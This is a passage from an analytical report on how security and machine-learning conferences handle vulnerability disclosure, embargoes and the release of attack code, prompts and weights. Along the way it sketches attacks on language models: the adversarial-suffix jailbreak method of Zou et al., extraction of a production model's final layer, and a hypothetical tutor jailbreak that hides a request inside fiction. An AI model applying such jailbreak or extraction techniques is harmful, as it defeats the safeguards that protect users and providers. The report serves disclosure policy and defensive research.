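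Telling the developer first can cause problems for researchers, however. A vendor may fix the system partway through a study, so the researcher can no longer repeat the measurements. Some researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues had dealt with vendors that broke embargoes, and they wanted to be free to depart from the usual procedure. Researchers may also fear being sued or losing access to the service.

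### What the security venues ask for

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX set the strictest rule of the four security venues. It expected authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they found it, and warned that it might reject a paper if they had not done so before submission and gave no convincing ethical argument for the delay. The argument had to show that waiting was better for users or for people in general, so wanting to finish the experiments undisturbed or keep a result from rivals would not be enough. USENIX also required authors to name the parties they had told and describe the outcome.

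The rules for 2027 are harder to interpret. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged. The organisers expect most papers that use established methods to need only limited ethical analysis, and want to reserve serious effort for new or substantial risks. They do not repeat the rule about disclosure on discovery, but they refer authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples, frameworks and resources.

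Authors could reasonably conclude either that immediate disclosure is now only advice or that reviewers will still judge a paper's ethics by it, since the organisers can still reject papers on ethical grounds. Disclosing immediately is safer for anyone who wants to get a paper accepted, and probably for users too.

The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to disclose vulnerabilities by the end of the rebuttal period, when they reply to the reviewers' first comments. The organisers strongly recommend disclosing before submission, and authors who haven't done so must explain why and describe their plans for disclosure. The chairs will consider a longer delay only in exceptional situations.

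The deadline exists because the conference doesn't accept papers conditionally. Reviewers can't accept a paper on the promise that its authors will contact the vendor later. They have to judge what the authors have done so far, and they may treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject. To keep submissions anonymous, the organisers also ask authors to leave out full CVE identifiers, which a reviewer could look up and perhaps use to find out who reported the vulnerability.

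In 2026, ACM CCS required papers that analysed real-world vulnerabilities to include an ethics section, and gave responsible disclosure as one example of how to reduce harm. For detailed guidance, the organisers followed the 2026 USENIX policy, which was stricter than the version USENIX was preparing for its next symposium.

NDSS asks for the least. Its 2027 call for papers addresses disclosure only for potentially high-impact vulnerabilities, and authors who report one should at least discuss their plan for disclosing it. The call sets no deadline, and the chairs will contact authors if they have concerns.

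Some smaller security conferences explicitly let authors submit a paper before telling the vendor. Financial Cryptography and Data Security adapted its *Ethics and Etiquette* rules for a March 2026 conference from those of IEEE S&P. The rules set the time for disclosure by counting back from publication. Authors must describe their disclosure plans in the submission but need not have carried them out. ACNS, a conference on cryptography and network security, uses the same wording. Both conferences have probably kept an older version of the IEEE S&P text, which would mean that IEEE S&P has since become stricter.

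The choice between these rules depends mostly on how likely attackers are to find the vulnerability too. If only the researcher knows about it, the developer loses little by hearing a few months later, as long as there is still time to fix it before publication. If others may already be exploiting it, waiting until the rebuttal deadline could allow months of avoidable harm. Researchers rarely know whether anyone else has found the vulnerability, which is a good reason to prefer the 2026 USENIX rule.

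### What the ML venues ask for

The NeurIPS code of ethics covers disclosure to developers in one sentence: authors whose papers expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". The 2026 NeurIPS handbook repeats it. The sentence sets no deadline and doesn't require the paper to mention whom the authors told or what happened next.

Deferring to the owner makes some sense, because a company's security team will handle a report faster if it arrives in the expected form and at the right address. But the rule also gives the owner a lot of control, and it doesn't cover companies whose procedures forbid researchers from publishing without permission. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher can announce a publication date and keep to it, which is how security researchers stopped vendors from leaving reports unaddressed.

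Read literally, the rule requires nothing if the owner has no procedure, which Piao and colleagues found is common among AI vendors. An author could then publish without warning anyone and still comply.

The rest of the code allows a more generous reading. NeurIPS also asks researchers to consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities and, if so, to take concrete steps to protect against them. A researcher who took that seriously would write to the system's maintainers, or to a coordinating body if nobody answered. The organisers surely want something closer to this, but they haven't written it down, and a student submitting a first paper can't be expected to work it out.

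The same difficulty arises when a reporting procedure exists but excludes the finding. A researcher who has found a jailbreak can read a policy that excludes jailbreaks, conclude that the company doesn't want the report, and publish. With open-weight models, it may also be unclear who the "system owner" is, since it could be the company that trained the model or any business running its own copy.

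ICML has no disclosure rule of its own. Its *Research Ethics* adapts parts of the NeurIPS code into a list of categories that reviewers can use to flag a paper. One category is "Privacy and Security", but its only example is about keeping people in a dataset from being identified. Authors have to follow a reference to the full NeurIPS code to find the sentence about system owners.

The ICLR code of ethics sets a broader but much less definite duty. Researchers must report any signs of "system risks that might result in harm". They should also tell the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy a system, about its limitations and potential problems. Read literally, this covers flaws that involve no attacker, which the security venues' disclosure rules do not. But the code does not specifically address vulnerabilities or when to report them, and the section it refers to for reporting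 is mainly about complaints over conduct and contributions at the conference. The organisers last reviewed the code in August 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, although they had planned to review it annually at first.

A vague rule is a particular problem at ICLR because submissions are public during review, so an author who waits for acceptance before contacting a vendor will have told the public first. Anyone submitting an attack on a working product needs to tell the developer before submitting or very soon afterwards, but the author guidelines don't say so.

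| Conference | When the developer should hear | Ethics statement |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | On discovery, unless a delay is better for people | Required |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No date; authors can consult the 2026 guidelines | Strongly encouraged |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | By the rebuttal deadline | Required when registering a paper |
| ACM CCS 2026 | As in the USENIX policy for 2026 | Required for real-world vulnerability analysis |
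| NDSS 2027 | No date; authors discuss a plan for high-impact vulnerabilities | Optional |
| NeurIPS 2026 | According to the owner's procedures | Checklist covering ethics and other topics |
| ICML 2026 | No rule of its own | Discussion of direct risks expected |
| ICLR 2027 | No specific rule | Optional |

The ML venues have a partial excuse, because their codes also have to cover biased hiring systems, surveillance, consent for using personal data, fair pay for research participants and the environmental impact of training. ML authors have also rarely had to deal with vulnerabilities in someone else's product, which are routine at USENIX. But attacks on commercial models are no longer unusual at ML venues, and another sentence or two in the NeurIPS code would cover cases where the product's owner has no disclosure procedure.

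### The Linux kernel affair

The security conferences' rules on research ethics are fairly recent. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, dated from 1998 to 2025. USENIX Security was the first to mention research ethics, in a single sentence in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, shortly after a scandal over a paper on "hypocrite commits".

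Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu at the University of Minnesota wrote the paper to show that a malicious contributor could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Anyone can propose changes to the kernel, which its maintainers then review. In 2020 the pair used false names to submit changes that appeared to fix small bugs but would have introduced vulnerabilities. By their account, they stepped in once a maintainer had approved a change, so none of the bad code entered the kernel. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects, and IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2021 conference.

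The maintainers had not agreed to take part and were furious. In April 2021, after more questionable changes arrived from the University of Minnesota, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university's contributions. Kernel developers reviewed years of its earlier changes. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper.

A rule requiring researchers to tell the developer before publication would not have prevented any of this. Wu and Lu say they told the maintainers first, before any code could do damage. The harm came from the experiment itself, which took up the maintainers' time without asking them and damaged their trust in contributors. Disclosure rules cover what researchers do after they find a vulnerability, so a conference needs other rules for how they search for one.

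USENIX's 2026 guidelines require authors who test a live service without consent to consider the costs to the provider and the effects on other users, and to explain why the experiment was necessary. USENIX also warns that a university ethics board's approval isn't enough, because such boards may not understand security research. Planting misleading text on public websites to see whether a company's AI model would learn from it would be quite similar to what Wu and Lu did, even if the researcher told the company before anyone else.

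How much the affair changed is uncertain. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 people, nine of whom mentioned it as a reason for the greater attention to ethics. One senior researcher thought it was only a catalyst and gave more weight to a wider change in society after the COVID pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement.

### Who enforces the rules

Among the security venues, USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS have ethics committees, while CCS leaves the job to the chairs of its subject tracks. Typically, a reviewer flags a paper, and one or two committee members read it, question the authors through the submission system, and try to resolve the problem. They can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs make the decision. The first USENIX committee, in 2022, consisted of 15 experienced reviewers. Two people who spoke to Hantke and colleagues said that USENIX added philosophers in 2025 and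 paired them with technical members.

NeurIPS also relies on flags. A flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers, who take up to five papers each, describe the risks, and suggest ways for the authors to reduce them. NeurIPS tells volunteers that this is "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and that the main committee alone decides what to accept. NeurIPS may reject a paper for grossly violating the code, but only in rare situations. In past cases, the organisers gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

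The ethics review processes at IEEE S&P and NeurIPS differ in tone, but both begin with a flag, and neither lets the ethics reviewers reject a paper. They differ more in what ordinary reviewers can do. At IEEE S&P, any reviewer may count missing disclosure against a paper, whether or not the ethics committee is involved. At NeurIPS, a reviewer would first have to find out what the system owner's procedure was and decide whether ignoring it was a violation, and the chairs would then have to consider the violation gross.

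ML conference organisers enforce some rules strictly, but they have put that effort into protecting the review process instead of the users of other people's products. ICML sends suspected plagiarism, fraud and collusion straight to the programme chairs, bypassing ethics review. In ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers warn that offenders may face sanctions and lose their submissions. They also keep a list of offenders, which they may share with other conferences on request.

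Several people pointed out to Hantke's team that any system based on flags will miss papers if the reviewers don't notice the problem, and one suggested that the committees also check a random sample. Another had seen one of the four security venues reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it. Security researchers generally seem to consider missing disclosure fixable, because authors can still contact the vendor during the rebuttal period, whereas nobody can undo the mistreatment of a study's participants. One ethics committee chair supported rejecting papers for missing disclosure if the call for papers had stated the requirement clearly.

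It is less clear how often authors tell developers. Hantke and colleagues provide the closest figures, from a keyword search of papers at the four security venues. In 2024, 22.3% of accepted papers contained ethics-related terms, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. Such terms were largely absent into the late 2000s. But a paper can mention an ethics board without having attacked anything, and the search didn't cover ML venues. The team also tried to build a keyword list for attack research, but gave up because the subject was too varied.

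These figures therefore can't show what share of attack papers report disclosure at either kind of venue. To measure that, someone would have to read a sample of attack papers from both kinds of venue and count how many report it. CERT/CC researchers wrote in 2020 that machine learning researchers usually published attacks without warning anyone. They were well placed to know, but this was their impression.

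### Do the rules breed box-ticking?

USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper, for its 2025 symposium. The requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of papers were rejected in the first cycle, mainly because ethics sections were missing. Leading conferences reject far more papers than that in an ordinary year, so the figure presumably refers to papers that the chairs turned away without a full review. Most of these authors had failed to include a section with the right content or in the right place, and had not necessarily done anything unethical.

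One programme chair said of the new requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Another senior researcher compared it to strict password policies. When a company makes staff use complicated passwords and change them often, people reuse old ones or choose weaker ones. In the same way, authors who resent an ethics requirement will do the minimum. There is already some evidence of this, as two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

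On the other hand, more than half of the people interviewed said that ethics sections helped them think about their research. Supporters also had a good argument for requiring the section in every paper, despite the complaint that most papers don't need one. They argued that the papers with the worst problems tend to come from authors who haven't realised that ethics applies to them, and that those authors would skip an optional section. Neither point settles the matter, because the 20 interviewees had all agreed to a long conversation about research ethics, which makes them more sympathetic than most researchers, and the study couldn't measure whether the sections changed anyone's behaviour.

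Guides are available to help authors comply. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 kinds of people and institutions that a project might affect, including software maintainers, end users, the research team and attackers. However, an author could copy the list into an appendix without learning anything from it.

Used properly, though, the list can reveal a risk that disclosure alone would miss. One example is the team's own earlier tool for finding vulnerabilities in the networking software of small devices. The researchers could warn the maintainers of the programs they had tested, but Davis and colleagues point out that an attacker could run the published tool on other programs, whose maintainers had received no warning. An attack on one language model that also works on others raises the same problem.

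The box-ticking objection is much stronger against compulsory essays than against compulsory disclosure. An author can fill a page with borrowed reflections on the public good, and a reviewer will struggle to prove the author insincere. Lying in a statement such as "We told the company on 3 March and it released a fix in May" is riskier, because the company could contradict it. A conference could therefore drop the essay and keep a short factual question for papers that report vulnerabilities.

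Hantke and his colleagues recommend keeping the ethics section compulsory but letting authors certify, after answering four short questions, that their work doesn't need one. Several of the security researchers they interviewed suggested a checklist like the one the machine learning conference NeurIPS uses. USENIX has gone further and made the whole ethics appendix optional for 2027. In its new call for papers, it no longer directly asks authors who write about vulnerabilities whom they told and what happened.

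## How long to hold a finding back

A researcher who has reported a vulnerability to the developer must then decide when to make it public. Security researchers usually set a waiting period, most often 45 or 90 days from the report. The ML venues set no such period, so a conference's reviewing schedule may determine when the public learns of an attack.

### Deadlines, embargoes and permanent withholding

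A disclosure deadline is the date on which a researcher will publish a finding, whether or not the problem has been fixed. For example, a researcher who finds that a museum's language-model audio guide will read out other visitors' email addresses might tell the museum that she will publish in 90 days. This puts pressure on the museum to repair the guide before the details come out.

An embargo is any period in which the people who know about a finding keep it from the public, such as the 90 days before the researcher's deadline. A conference embargo is narrower because it only delays the paper. If a conference accepts her paper in December and she asks it to keep the paper off its website until the event in August, that gives the museum no reason to hurry. The museum may have finished its repair months earlier, or may never have heard of the problem.

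The researcher can withhold details permanently. She might report that the guide leaked addresses but never reveal what she typed to make it do so. She can also withhold one part, such as the attack code, and publish the rest.

### Where 45 and 90 days come from

On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on the Bugtraq mailing list that from 9 October it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. This was a large change for an organisation that had worked in near secrecy.

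Supporters of faster disclosure thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also conceded that CERT/CC would be blamed whatever it did. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the new policy to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

CERT/CC's 45-day limit is still in force. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter period would not realistically help. CERT/CC doesn't simply wait for a fix because, in its experience, people who see no responsible route to publication often feel forced to publish on their own to put pressure on the vendor. It will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, and later if the repair means changing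 a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC says it counts the 45 days from its first attempt to make contact, so a company gains no time by not replying.

The 90-day window comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team chose 90 days as a deadline that would be demanding but possible for vendors to meet.

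Project Zero originally published a vulnerability as soon as a fix came out, or on day 90 if there was none. That left users little time to install the fix. From January 2020 the team waited the full 90 days even when the vendor finished early, as Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* reported. In 2021 it adopted the present "90+30" rule, which is meant to give the vendor 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021).

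The two periods can add up to less than 120 days. If a vendor releases a fix on day 10, Project Zero publishes the details on day 40. If the vendor releases nothing, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. A vendor that commits to finishing within 14 days after the deadline can have an extension, but the details still come out by day 120. When attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, Google gives the vendor only seven days to release a fix.

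Vendors mostly meet Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities the team counted between February 2015, when an extension became available, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The remaining 60 became public with no patch. The team also found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, but it had no comparison group, so some vendors might have become faster without the deadline. Google understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' findings.

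In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero announces within about a week of reporting a vulnerability which vendor it has written to, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical information (Willis, 2025). The aim is to alert companies further down the supply chain. For example, a chipmaker may have fixed its driver while the phone makers who use the chip have yet to pass the fix on to customers.

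On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 of that year's reports as fixed, half of them within 42 days. The 42-day figure makes vendors look somewhat faster than they are, because it leaves out slow repairs that were still pending. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

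Parts of this scheme suit AI models poorly. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model for everyone in an afternoon, and users have nothing to install, so the extra 30 days protect hardly anyone. For an open-weight model, 30 days may be far too short, since many people will keep using old copies indefinitely. An early announcement without details could still be useful to a shop that has built its assistant on another company's model and needs to know that a fix is coming.

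Few conferences specify how many days researchers may hold a finding back. Financial Cryptography and Data Security considers a delay of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. It would accept a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when a vendor shows convincingly that the vulnerability was previously unknown and that the fix needs more time to reach everyone. Transluce, which reports flaws in AI models, limits its own delay to 60 days.

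### A calendar for one flaw

The table shows when the public could learn the details, by different routes, if a researcher found a vulnerability in a commercial model on 1 August 2026 and reported it the same day.

| Date | Days since report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2026 or later | 0 or more | A preprint appears, on a day the authors choose |
| 15 September | 45 | CERT/CC's usual publication date |
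| 25 September | 55 | ICLR 2027 papers are due; they may become public at once |
| 30 October | 90 | A 90-day deadline expires |
| 5 November | 96 | ICLR releases reviews |
| 29 November | 120 | Last possible date under the 90+30 rule, apart from rare exceptions |
| 14 January 2027 | 166 | Final versions of USENIX first-cycle papers are due; publication follows |
| 11 August 2027 | 375 | USENIX releases embargoed papers |

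At a security venue, the vendor's deadline normally passes long before the conference publishes the paper. First-cycle submissions to USENIX are due on 25 August, and authors hear the decision on 3 December. The vendor's 90 days run out between those dates, at least 76 days before the paper can appear on the conference's website. Authors have until 11 February, four weeks after the final version is due, to request an embargo, so in practice papers may not go online until then. Second-cycle papers all appear on the first day of the symposium, 11 August.

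The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes papers sooner after acceptance. Authors have a month to prepare the final version, which then goes online immediately, even though the symposium isn't until May 2027.

Because both conferences allow preprints during review, neither timetable determines when the public learns about the vulnerability. Our researcher could post her paper on 30 October, when the deadline expires, while the USENIX reviewers are still considering it. She could also have posted it on 2 August without breaking the preprint rules, although she would have had trouble defending this in an ethics section. Similarly, a conference embargo keeps only the conference's copy offline until August, so it protects users only if the authors also hold back their preprint.

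An embargo until August would also last more than four times as long as a 90-day window. If the vendor fixed the model in October, the remaining nine months of secrecy do little for users. If the vendor has done nothing by then, the embargo removes the only pressure on it to act.

### Submissions that anyone can read

ICLR's timetable causes the opposite problem, because a submission can become public before the vendor's time is up. ICLR has published two sets of dates for 2027. The call for papers gives 25 September for submissions and 5 November for reviews, each at least a week later than in the author guidelines. The home page matches the call, so the later dates are probably right.

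Neither set includes the date when submissions become public. For the 2025 conference, ICLR said this would happen "immediately once submitted". If that still holds, a paper about our researcher's vulnerability would be public on 25 September, with 35 of the vendor's 90 days remaining. Even if papers become public only when the reviews do, publication and the vendor's deadline are only six days apart. To give the vendor 90 days before the submission date, she would have needed to report the vulnerability by 27 June.

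She also can't change her mind after the deadline. Suppose the vendor writes on 26 September to ask for another month. Under ICLR's author guidelines, she can't edit her submission until reviews are released. If she withdrew the paper, it would stay online and her name would be added immediately. She can upload a revised version in November, but the site keeps the original.

Editors of a confidential venue could handle the same request by email. ICLR's organisers have good reasons for openness, including fairness to reviewers, but those reasons concern weak or careless papers and don't justify making a careful paper about an unrepaired product public on a fixed day. ICLR already lets authors post a link to their code that only reviewers and area chairs can see. Allowing the same restriction on a paper's text until an announced disclosure deadline would remove most of the conflict, and every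 submission would still become public.

ICLR's size would make such a delay hard to administer. In October 2026 the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions for 2027 at 60,000, more than in all earlier years combined. The organisers can't check that many papers for undisclosed vulnerabilities before opening them to the public, so they would have to rely on authors to ask for the delay. Among so many papers, casual readers may miss a dangerous one, but the vendor could miss it too, and an attacker can have a language model search the whole collection.

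### An illustrative calculation

Waiting to publish helps when it reduces the number of "exposed" days, meaning days when the vulnerability is unrepaired and at least one possible attacker knows about it. If the researcher publishes at once, all the days before the repair are exposed. If she waits, a day is exposed only if an attacker has found the same vulnerability independently.

Let r be the rate of rediscovery per day. The chance that somebody has found the vulnerability by day s is then 1 − e^(−rs). Adding up this chance over a private period of t days gives the expected number of exposed days:

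t − (1 − e^(−rt))/r

Take r = 0.002, which gives roughly an even chance of rediscovery within a year. The result depends heavily on what the vendor does:

| What the vendor does | Exposed days if published at once | Exposed days with a 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes it on day 60 in either case | 60 | about 3.5 |
| Has no fix for a year | 365 | about 283 |
| Starts only after publication and needs 30 days | 30 | about 38 |

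If the vendor fixes the flaw during the 90 private days, holding the finding back prevents nearly all the exposure. If there is no fix for a year, those 90 days contribute about 7.6 days of exposure, and the remaining 275 days are all exposed. The hold then prevents about 82 days of exposure, and would prevent no more if the fix took ten years, because it only delays the start of full exposure.

The vendor in the last row does nothing until the vulnerability is public, so a hold delays its repair from day 30 to day 120. Users are exposed for 30 days after publication in either case, and a hold adds any exposure before publication. Waiting therefore can't reduce total exposure, however low the rate of rediscovery. For this reason, a researcher who agrees to wait should ask the vendor for signs of progress.

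The right value of r is very uncertain. RAND estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities in a year, which makes r about 0.00016 per day. At that rate, the exposure in the first row falls from 3.5 days to about seven hours.

AI tools have probably greatly increased the rate at which different people find the same vulnerability. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises a 2026 argument against the 90-day window by Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. Anand reported a serious fault in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. He also describes a Linux vulnerability for which a researcher had negotiated a five-day embargo so that distributors could prepare patches together. Other people had independently found the same kind of vulnerability and published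 it within hours.

Anand's ten other reporters were honest, so they don't count as attackers. But suppose there is one attacker for every ten people who report a fault. In the shop's case, that means one attacker every 42 days on average, or an r of about 0.024 per day. If a vendor needs 60 days to repair the fault, users would be exposed for about 28 of those days on average, even if the researcher kept quiet.

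Anand concludes that researchers should push for shorter windows. A few striking cases can't establish how common rediscovery has become, but even if they are typical, a shorter window reduces exposure only if it makes the vendor work faster. If our researcher publishes on day 30 and the repair still arrives on day 60, the expected exposure rises from 28 days to about 39. Anand also asks vendors to treat critical reports as emergencies from the moment they arrive, which is as essential to his argument as the shorter window.

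He also turned published patches for the web framework React into a working attack in 30 minutes, with a language model's help. Project Zero thinks attackers soon learn the details of a flaw by studying its patch, and gives this as a reason for not keeping the details secret much longer after a fix. Attackers can't download and compare the changes a company makes to a model on its own servers, so holding back the details after a repair may give somewhat more protection there.

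The calculation omits several things that a researcher has to judge case by case. It counts a day on which one attacker knows about the vulnerability the same as a day on which everybody does, which makes early publication look safer than it is. It also leaves out some benefits of publication, since users may protect themselves once they know and other researchers may start work on a defence. It assumes that a repair works completely and reaches everyone at once. It also assumes a steady rate of discovery, but the person who handled Anand's report had seen almost identical reports arrive in waves. Finally, it ignores severity, so a day of leaked email addresses counts the same as a day of help with a weapon.

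### Two attacks on language models

Two well-known papers on language models show the difference a repair makes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the ordinary paid interface to OpenAI's models to recover the whole final layer of two older models for less than $20. This layer turns a model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. They also learned the exact width of the more recent GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret.

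The attack depended on how much numerical detail the interface gave customers, which providers could change without retraining their models. Carlini and his colleagues told the affected services before publishing. They asked OpenAI for permission before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. By the time the paper appeared in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. This case is close to the first row of the table, where a private period helps most.

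The finding could not have stayed private much longer. Three days after the paper appeared, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California posted a paper on a very similar attack that they had developed independently. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that keeping the finding private for a year would not have protected anyone.

The other paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, appeared in July 2023. The team used open-weight models to automatically generate strings of text that often made a model comply when added to a request it would normally refuse. Many of the strings also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the team had never seen, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

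Zou and his colleagues told the companies before publishing, and the companies could block the particular strings in the paper. But the method could produce new strings, and nobody knew how to make a model resist them all, so the general weakness would have remained after a 90-day hold. The open-weight models also had no central copy to protect. The team argued that similar techniques were already in the literature and that any determined group would have found the attack.

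When a vendor can't or won't fix a vulnerability, Google Project Zero publishes the details without waiting for the deadline. The team reasons that if the vendor doesn't regard the report as a security problem, there is no reason to keep it secret. Applied to AI companies, this rule would allow immediate publication of any jailbreak that a vendor declined to fix. That goes too far, because a jailbreak may work for anyone who can copy and paste. By contrast, Project Zero argues that its own unfixed reports help attackers very little, because each usually covers only one step of an attack and takes a lot of skill to turn into something usable.

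"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (Zou et al., 2023) printed strings of text that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse, and described a general method for finding more. Companies could block the printed strings within days or weeks, so it made sense to keep those private until then. Holding back the method made less sense, because no fix was known and other researchers needed to know about the method before they could look for one.

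## Releasing or withholding attack code, prompts and models

Zou and his colleagues had to decide what to publish as well as when. A researcher who finds an attack on a model can release up to four things: news that the attack exists, the method, working code or prompts, and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Suppose a researcher studies an AI homework tutor that gives away answers when a pupil asks for a play about a teacher. She could report only that pupils can get answers out of it, or she could also describe the method, which is to hide the request in a piece of fiction. She could go further and release the exact wording of a working prompt, or code that turns any homework question into a suitable scene. If she had retrained a copy of the tutor so that it never refused, she could also release its weights.

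| What the author releases | Use to a defender | Use to a scientist repeating the work | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | A warning | Very little | A reason to start looking |
| The method | A starting point for a general defence | Enough to rebuild the experiment, with effort | A plan, for those able to carry it out |
| Code or prompts | A ready-made test for a repair | The means to repeat the result closely | An attack that works until someone blocks it |
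| Weights | A model to examine in detail | The exact system in the paper | A tool that nobody can take back |

How much attackers gain also depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication is most useful to people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A new idea mainly helps skilled attackers, code helps those who could not have written it, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

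Withholding code mainly hinders less skilled attackers. It probably hinders them less than it did in 2020, since they can now ask a language model to write a program from a published description. Withholding exact prompts still makes a difference, because anyone can paste a published prompt into a chatbot.

### What the conferences ask for

Security conferences' written rules seem to favor sharing artifacts (the code, data, prompts and weights behind a paper) more than machine learning conferences' rules do. This differs from the fields' reputations, since machine learning researchers are known for sharing everything and security researchers for secrecy.

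For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required authors to share their artifacts when they submitted the paper. They could withhold material to stop people from using an attack "before defenses are deployed", but they had to explain why in an appendix. Reviewers judged the explanation, and USENIX warned in its call for artifacts that if authors did not convince them, they would have to provide the material or their paper would not be published.

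The exception covered only the sensitive items, so a team with harmless code and a dangerous list of prompts still had to publish the code. For the prompts, USENIX recommended the restricted-access option on Zenodo, a public archive where readers can ask the authors for a file. If the team also restricted access to the harmless code, its paper could lose its acceptance.

The 2027 rules are milder. USENIX now "encourages" authors to release artifacts and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to. It also asks authors to show reviewers the withheld material if possible. This is sensible for jailbreaks because reviewers can check that the attack works before the public hears about it. The new wording also fits jailbreaks better because USENIX no longer assumes that a defence is coming. Under the 2026 wording, a team could have withheld an attack indefinitely while waiting for a defence that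 nobody knew how to build.

For its 2027 symposium, IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share artifacts but doesn't require it. Its evaluators will accept an exploit whose release the authors have delayed, but they expect everything they evaluate to become public eventually. A team that plans to keep its prompts private permanently probably can't have them checked there, though it could have at USENIX in 2026.

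In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but they must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as a detailed description or access to a hosted model. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to it, as with a new open-source benchmark. NeurIPS also asks authors who release data or models with a high risk of misuse what safeguards they have put in place, such as usage rules, limits on access or safety filters.

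The NeurIPS code of ethics contains the same two requests, for enough information to reproduce the results and for controlled use of risky models. Neither document explains what to do when the two conflict. The conflict is sharpest for a benchmark made of jailbreak prompts, because the prompts are both the main contribution and the main risk. Since 2026, NeurIPS has required authors in its datasets track to attach a machine-readable description of a dataset's limitations and intended use (NeurIPS, 2026). This may help careful researchers, but it won't stop other people from misusing the dataset.

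Security researchers' reputation for not sharing working code is partly deserved. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking the artifacts of nearly 750 machine learning papers published at four security venues between 2013 and 2022, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026). *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that only 40% of the papers came with artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. The study didn't cover ML venues, so it can't show whether papers there did any better.

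Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* that all the leading security conferences now have artifact policies and evaluate the artifacts authors submit.

### What an artifact badge means

Evaluators at security venues award badges for a paper's artifact, and these appear with the published paper. To earn "Available", authors must put the artifact in a permanent public archive. A personal website or GitHub page isn't enough, because the owner could delete it. "Functional" means the artifact is complete and documented, and runs on someone else's computer. For "Reproduced", the evaluators must use it to obtain the paper's main results, within an agreed tolerance.

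These are the counts from *USENIX Security*, a page of statistics on the symposium's artifacts, and from the result lists for USENIX, NDSS and IEEE S&P on secartifacts, a website that collects them:

| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | 149 | 51 | 44 |
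| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 |

USENIX evaluators reproduced the results of 70% of the available artifacts in 2024 but only 30% in the first cycle of 2026. The drop more likely reflects a policy change than a decline in quality. In 2025, USENIX made sharing compulsory but left the other two checks optional. Before that, most authors who submitted an artifact wanted all three badges, but many now do only what is required. The number of reproduced papers still rose from 99 to 150 in the first year of the new policy.

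Attack papers can meet the requirement too. The 2026 list includes papers on prompt injection and on jailbreaking voice assistants, both with the "Available" badge. The badge doesn't necessarily mean that everything was released, since USENIX let authors keep sensitive items in a separate, restricted archive.

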